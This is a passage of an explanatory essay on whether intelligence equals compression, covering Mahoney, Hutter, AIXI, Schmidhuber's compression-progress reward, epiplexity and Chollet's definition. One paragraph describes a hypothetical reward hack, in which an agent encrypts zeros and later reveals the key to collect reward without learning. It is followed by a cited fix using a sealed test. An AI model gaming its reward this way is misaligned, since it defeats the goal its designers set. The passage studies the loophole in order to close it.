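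Koepke and colleagues mention an old version of this worry. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll held that each animal lives in its own perceptual world, made up largely of warmth for a tick and largely of echoes for a bat. Wittgenstein wrote that we could not understand a lion even if it could talk, because its life is so unlike ours.

Current language models differ from the lion because they are trained to predict human writing, which is full of friends. A model that could not tell friends from strangers would predict novels and letters badly. Predicting them well involves many of the questions that led people to the concept of a friend, so training favours learning something close to it. Training an AI only on telescope images would not favour learning this concept, although the AI might still learn about carbon.

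The division between physical and social concepts is therefore only a rough guide, and "diamond" is partly social too. A laboratory-grown stone has the same crystal lattice as a mined one, so a function that measures the mass of diamond would count both, but some people buying an engagement ring would not count the laboratory-grown one.

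## Is intelligence nothing more than compression?

A good enough predictor of human writing would have to learn much of what people know. Some researchers go further and equate intelligence with the ability to compress. Others think intelligence requires compression but also goals, planning or speed.

### Who holds the identity claim?

Mahoney makes the boldest version of this claim in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, an essay about a contest that uses the same Wikipedia text as the Hutter Prize. Mahoney calls compression "equivalent to general intelligence" and supports this with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

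Suppose a machine knows the probability P of every string of text that people might write. When the judge asks a question q, the machine can work out how likely a person would be to give the answer a:

P(a|q) = P(qa) / P(q),

where qa is the question followed by the answer. If the question has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ and the question followed by "yes" has a probability of 2⁻⁴², the machine should say "yes" a quarter of the time. Its answers then follow the same distribution as people's, and the judge has nothing to go on. A perfect text compressor needs exactly these probabilities, so it could pass the test.

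However, according to *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, optimal text compression is harder than passing Turing's test. A judge with a mistaken idea of how people write may find a machine's answers more typical of a person than a real person's answers. A machine can therefore pass without knowing P exactly, so perfect compression is sufficient for passing but not necessary.

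Hutter claims less than Mahoney. In the Hutter Prize FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, he describes intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He names compression and utility maximisation as two key concepts for a formal definition. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the agent. The contest's main page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, says only that compressing well is "closely related to intelligence".

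Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, applies compression to more of mental life than either of them. An agent that compresses its own history saves bits by creating an internal symbol for anything that keeps recurring. Because the agent is involved in everything it does and sees, it needs a symbol for itself, and Schmidhuber suggests calling the agent conscious whenever that symbol is active. But he also accepts that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems that come from outside, with compression as a means.

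### Is understanding compression?

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin similarly wrote that "comprehension is compression". Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, credit Daniel Wilkenfeld with bringing the idea into the philosophy of understanding in 2018. Wilkenfeld holds that a person understands something to the extent that they can generate useful information about it from a shorter description. This definition depends on usefulness, which a count of bits does not measure.

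Queloz and Beckmann reject the view that intelligence is nothing more than compression. They define understanding as having a mental model that captures the structure of a subject well enough to help with prediction and compression. On this view, compression is a by-product of understanding. Their main example is the astronomer Tycho Brahe's catalogue of planetary positions. Kepler shortened it by finding three laws of planetary motion. A stenographer could also shorten it by abbreviating recurring terms, but this would not help anyone predict where Venus will be next month.

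Someone who equates intelligence with compression can reply that the stenographer compresses less than Kepler, but that is true only when there are enough observations. Suppose an observation takes 100 bits in full, 60 in shorthand and 15 with Kepler's laws, which leave only a small error to record. Stating the laws takes another 5,000 bits. Over 10,000 observations, the laws still save far more than the shorthand. Over 50 observations, Kepler's version takes 5,750 bits and the shorthand takes 3,000. Judged by length alone, the stenographer would then understand the planets better than Kepler, although shorthand contains nothing about planets.

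Queloz and Beckmann conclude that we should ask which structure a compressor has picked up. A zip program finds real patterns in strings of characters, whereas Kepler found patterns in how the planets move. The same question applies to language models, which could save bits by modelling the world or by modelling how people write.

Their example from logic shows that the value of a compression also depends on its use. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and the other logical operators from a single one, ↑, which means "not both". This shortens the list of operators, but "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), which has seven symbols instead of three, not counting brackets. The change isn't worthwhile for everyday reasoning, because statements get longer, but it is a discovery for someone studying the foundations of logic.

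### Pebbles and tigers

Lossless compression gives every bit the same weight, whatever the bit describes. Suppose a walker passes 100,000 pebbles a year and meets one tiger. A better model of pebble colours saves a hundredth of a bit per pebble, or 1,000 bits over the year. A better model of rustling grass raises the predicted probability of a tiger, at the moment one appears, from 1/1,000 to 1/2, which saves log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. If the walker has room for only one model, the pebble model gives the shorter description.

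Hutter responds to a related worry, that lossless compression wastes effort on noise. He argues that all contestants have to encode the same noise, so it gives nobody an advantage. Adding a table of corrections can also make a lossy compressor lossless. What looks like noise may also be informative. For example, a writer who swaps y and z may be using a keyboard from a particular country. Mahoney adds that text contains little information to discard. If there are 1,000 ways to word a sentence, ignoring which one the writer chose saves only about 10 bits.

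These answers work well for an encyclopedia, because its writers have already left out most of what nobody cares about, but they work less well for sensory data. By Mahoney's own figures, recorded speech of reasonable quality takes about 8,000 bits a second, but its words alone should take only about 20. Nearly all the bits describe the voice and the room, so a learner with limited memory that tried to reduce the total would spend most of its effort on those details.

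If we gave the tiger more weight by counting its bits a thousand times, the tiger model would win by 9,000 to 1,000. But that weight comes from what tigers do to walkers, which a record of how often tigers appear doesn't contain. The information bottleneck and condensation have the same limitation. The information bottleneck requires somebody to specify what information is relevant. In Demski's account of condensation, a good filing system makes it easy to find whatever is relevant to a question, but the theory doesn't specify the questions.

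Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent with rewards, is one source of the weights. The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from then on. The agent estimates how good an action is by adding the next reward to the estimated value of the situation that follows. In 2020 Christopher Grimm and colleagues proposed that a model only has to be "value equivalent" to the real environment. This means that the calculation gives the same average result in the model as in reality, for a chosen set of ways of acting and a chosen set of value estimates.

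If pebbles are brown or grey and a tiger is present or absent, there are four possible situations, which take 2 bits to tell apart when all are equally likely. If colour never affects the rewards, a model that tracks only the tiger is value equivalent and takes 1 bit. Google DeepMind's program MuZero, which learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, uses a model of roughly this kind. The model predicts rewards, values and promising moves, and is not trained to reconstruct the screen.

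The disadvantage appears when the goal changes. If the walker starts collecting grey pebbles, a model that tracks only tigers is useless. A general world model needs to keep some details that do not matter yet, and choosing them requires some idea of what the agent will want later.

### Who decides what to study?

Steven Byrnes raised this problem in a comment on Ruthenis's *Research Agenda*, the plan for a readable world model without an agent attached. There is practically no end to what one could find out about the world. Somebody who cared about wrinkled shirts could prove theorems about wrinkle patterns, or test experimentally whether a sheep's diet affects how its wool creases. Byrnes argues that only an agent that wants something can decide which of these facts are worth knowing.

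Ruthenis gives two answers. The first is to train the compressor only on data about the subject people want to understand. The second is that a world model does not need to contain every idea in finished form. People can imagine a triangular light bulb by combining concepts they already have. A human operator could arrive at an invention the same way, by choosing which parts of the model to combine.

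This is a reasonable defence of building a world model with no wants of its own. It also supports Byrnes's main point, because the wants now come from the people who choose the data and ask the questions. If nobody has ever measured what Byrnes's sheep eat, no choice of existing data will help, and somebody has to decide to run the experiment.

### What AIXI adds to prediction

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, shows what must be added to a compressor to make it act. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. AIXI considers every program that would have produced the history so far, giving more weight to shorter ones, as in Solomonoff induction. It then calculates the average total reward each plan would bring, up to some time limit, and takes the first action of the best plan.

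Mahoney summarises Hutter's result by saying that the best behaviour is to guess that the shortest program consistent with the history controls the environment. This is a simplification. Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers, once, and only two programs fit its history. Under a 20-bit program, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right gives nothing. Under a 22-bit program, the left gives nothing and the right gives a reward of 10. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the probabilities are 80% and 20%. The expected reward is therefore 0.8 for the left lever and 2 for the right. AIXI pulls the right lever, although the shortest program predicts that it gives nothing.

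If the longer program predicted a reward of 3 instead, with its length unchanged, the right lever would be worth only 0.6 and AIXI would pull the left. The history and its shortest program would be the same in both cases, so compressing the past does not determine what to do next.

Those who hold that intelligence is compression can reply that goals are not part of intelligence, since two equally clever people may want different things. The planning part of AIXI is a few lines of mathematics that never change, so everything the agent learns about its world is in the predictor.

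But those few lines are impossible to run. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 actions. Hutter also designed a version that considers only programs of up to l bits and gives each a limited time t, but its computing time grows as t × 2ˡ. For programs of 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ times t. Any practical agent has to know which plans to ignore, and this knowledge is a large part of what we call skill.

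A compressor could get some of this skill from records of skilled people. A program that predicts a chess grandmaster's next move can also play that move, just as Mahoney's machine answers questions by predicting a person's answers. This reply is strong wherever such records exist. But DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself. It had no games to compress until it had played them, and the games it played depended on its attempts to win.

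### A reward for getting better at compression

Schmidhuber proposes making compression itself the goal. The agent stores its whole history and keeps improving the program that compresses it. Whenever a new version of the program encodes the history in fewer bits, the agent receives a reward proportional to the bits saved. A reinforcement learner then looks for actions that will lead to more of these rewards.

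Schmidhuber's agent is rewarded for compression progress, so it looks for regularities that it has not found yet but could find. An agent rewarded for compression itself could sit in a dark room, where everything is predictable, and one rewarded for surprise could stare at television static, which never becomes predictable. Schmidhuber's agent would ignore both because it could learn nothing from them. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) studies how far an agent can predict which data will bring compression progress.

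This partly answers Byrnes's objection, because the agent now has a reason to run experiments. But it might still spend all its time studying wrinkled shirts, as long as there was more to discover about them. Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help the agent with tasks it is given from outside, and says that this assumption ignores the possibility of harmful curiosity.

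The reward also has a loophole, which Yudkowsky pointed out after a talk by Schmidhuber in 2009. The agent could build a device that encrypts a long string of zeros with a secret key and reveals the key later. A million encrypted zeros look random, so they take about a million bits to store. Once the agent has the key, it can replace them with a short program and the few hundred bits of the key, and collect a reward of nearly a million bits. It can repeat this with new keys without learning anything about the world outside the device.

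Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, prove that one version of the reward is safe from this kind of cheating. They measure progress on a fixed test that the agent cannot choose or alter. If E is the model's average loss on the test, the reward at each step is E before the step minus E after it. When we add up these rewards, all the intermediate values cancel:

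total reward = E at the start − E at the end.

If the loss starts at 5 bits and cannot go below 2, the agent's total reward can never exceed 3 bits, however long it runs. Yudkowsky's device yields no reward unless it improves the model's performance on the test.

The guarantee depends on subtracting reward when the model gets worse. Otherwise, the agent could repeatedly let its loss rise from 4 bits to 5 and fall back to 4, collecting 1 bit of reward each time for relearning the same thing. The guarantee also depends on measuring progress with the fixed test. In one of Mittal and Gupta's experiments, progress measured on data the agent chose was about 40 times the progress on the fixed test.

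They also used the reward to decide what a model should practise. The model could learn 24 of the 32 families of grid puzzles, and the other 8 were pure noise.

| How the system chose its practice | Accuracy | Share of practice spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on the fixed test | 38.7% | 21.9% |
| Size of the prediction error | 33.8% | 50.4% |
| At random | 37.6% | 25.0% |
| Learnable puzzles only | 39.1% | 0% |

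When the agent was rewarded for prediction errors, it spent half its practice on noise, as Schmidhuber would expect. But rewarding it for progress beat random choice by only about one percentage point, which is weak support for compression progress as a powerful drive. Random choice was hard to beat here, though, because three-quarters of the families were learnable. The fixed test also raises the question of relevance again, because whoever writes the test chooses the agent's goal. For example, the agent will study pebbles if the test is about pebbles.

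### Short programs that take too long

A program's length does not depend on how long it takes to run. The rules of chess plus an instruction to search every possible game make a very short description of perfect play, but no computer could finish the search. AlphaZero's trained network takes up megabytes and plays superbly in seconds. Judged by Kolmogorov complexity alone, what AlphaZero learned adds almost nothing to the rules, because a short program could regenerate it from them.

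*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* makes a similar complaint about the contest, whose penalty on program size excludes the large models that now predict text best. The essay proposes dropping the penalty, giving entrants a fixed amount of computing, and testing them on future edits to Wikipedia. Entrants can't memorise text that does not exist yet, so the contest would no longer need the penalty to prevent cheating.

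In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett defined the logical depth of an object as the running time of the fastest program that produces it, among programs at most a few bits longer than the shortest. A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A string of coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest program contains the string itself and only has to print it. A deep object has a short description, but computing the object from any such description takes a long time.

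Bennett's example is a table of the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century. It contains little information beyond the laws of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner the work of calculating each day's positions. Much expertise seems to save work in the same way. A doctor who recognises a disease at a glance may know only what a reader could eventually work out from a library, but the patient needs the diagnosis sooner than that.

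Epiplexity measures what a learner with limited time can extract from data. To define it, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* takes the minimum description length sum and allows only programs that finish within a time limit T. Let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X)),

where |P| is the program's length and P(X) is the probability it gives to the data. The epiplexity of the data is |P*|, the number of bits in the best program. The second term, for that program, is the time-bounded entropy, which covers everything that still looks random to such a learner.

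Nobody can search all programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods is essentially the one Yang and colleagues used for image classifiers, which adds up how far the loss on each symbol exceeds the final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 5 bits to 3 over 1,000 symbols, the network has learned roughly 1,000 bits. The estimate is zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss falls almost at once. The researchers call this method rough and use a slower, more rigorous one for their most careful comparisons.

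Their clearest experiment uses cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Language models saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The rules are all equally short, but they gave very different results.

| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | simple and repetitive | low | low |
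| 30 | apparently random | high | low |
| 54 | complex, with recurring patterns | medium | high |

How much a model needs to learn depends partly on how much computation it can do. Under rule 54, small patterns travel along the row and collide, and a model that learns how they behave can predict part of the outcome without simulating every step. When the researchers let a network write out the intermediate rows as well, it needed more computation at first. Past a certain amount, its total description length and epiplexity both dropped suddenly, probably because it had learned to apply the simple rule 48 times.

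The chess experiment is harder to reconcile with the claim that intelligence is nothing more than compression. The researchers trained models on the same games in two formats. One listed the moves followed by the final position, and the other gave the final position first. The second format is harder to predict, because the model has to work out how the game could have reached that position. With enough compute, it led to higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, so the data took more bits in total. Yet the models trained on this format learned something more useful, despite compressing their data less well. They later did about as well as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

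This does not contradict the correlations between bits per character and benchmark scores, because those compared models on the same text. It does show that when the data differ, a low total is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. The researchers also warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee usefulness, because a model may learn a great deal of structure that is irrelevant to the next task.

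A defender could accept all this and say that intelligence is compression within a time limit. This is a natural revision, since epiplexity comes from a sum of description lengths. But it replaces one number with many, one for each time limit, and a doctor in an emergency needs a different limit from a mathematician with a year to work.

### How fast can it learn something new?

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, defined intelligence in 2019 as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In his view, skill at a particular task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy it with enough built-in knowledge or practice. Leaving out the weights for different tasks and courses of training, his formula averages

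generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

over a range of tasks. Priors are what the system already knows about a task when it starts, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. If two systems reach the same skill at the same tasks and one needs twice as much of the two combined, it is half as intelligent by this measure.

Chollet defines generalisation difficulty, priors and experience with conditional Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose every training example shows an object moving one cell to the right, but some test grids contain a wall that stops it. The shortest rule for the examples is "move right". If 40 of the full solution's 100 bits are still missing once we have this rule, the generalisation difficulty is 40/100, or 0.4. Priors are the share of the solution that the system's starting state already supplies. Chollet measures experience in the same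 units.

The example also shows how the shortest description of past data can fail. The training grids give no reason to add a clause about walls, so the shortest description leaves it out. CompressARC partly addresses this by compressing the new grid together with the examples, which lets it take account of anything unusual in the new grid. But that grid shows only that there is a wall, so the system must get the idea that walls stop objects from its priors or from other experience.

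Description length can capture more of Chollet's idea if we measure it during learning instead of looking only at a file's final size. Hutter recommends doing this for neural networks by counting the network's error on each item before it learns from that item. Suppose two learners both start at 5 bits per symbol and improve steadily to 1 bit, but one takes 100 symbols and the other 10,000. The fast learner uses about 200 more bits than if it had known everything from the start, and the slow one uses about 20,000 more. Both end up predicting equally well, but the faster learner has the shorter total code. Hutter argues that this kind of compression covers learning from few examples, transfer between tasks and most other forms of learning.

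It does so only if the stream of data contains the new tasks. A learner that compresses an encyclopedia quickly may be slow to learn to juggle. Chollet's measure also depends on which tasks we include. The Hutter Prize counts all built-in knowledge, because it adds the length of the whole program to the score, while Chollet counts only the built-in knowledge that helps with the task at hand. Under his measure, a large library of chess openings would not count against a system learning to cook.

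Neither measure includes computing time. Chollet mentions that it could be added but leaves it out of the formula, and an online code is scored only by its length in bits. A learner that needs a year to learn from each example could therefore score as well as one that needs a second.
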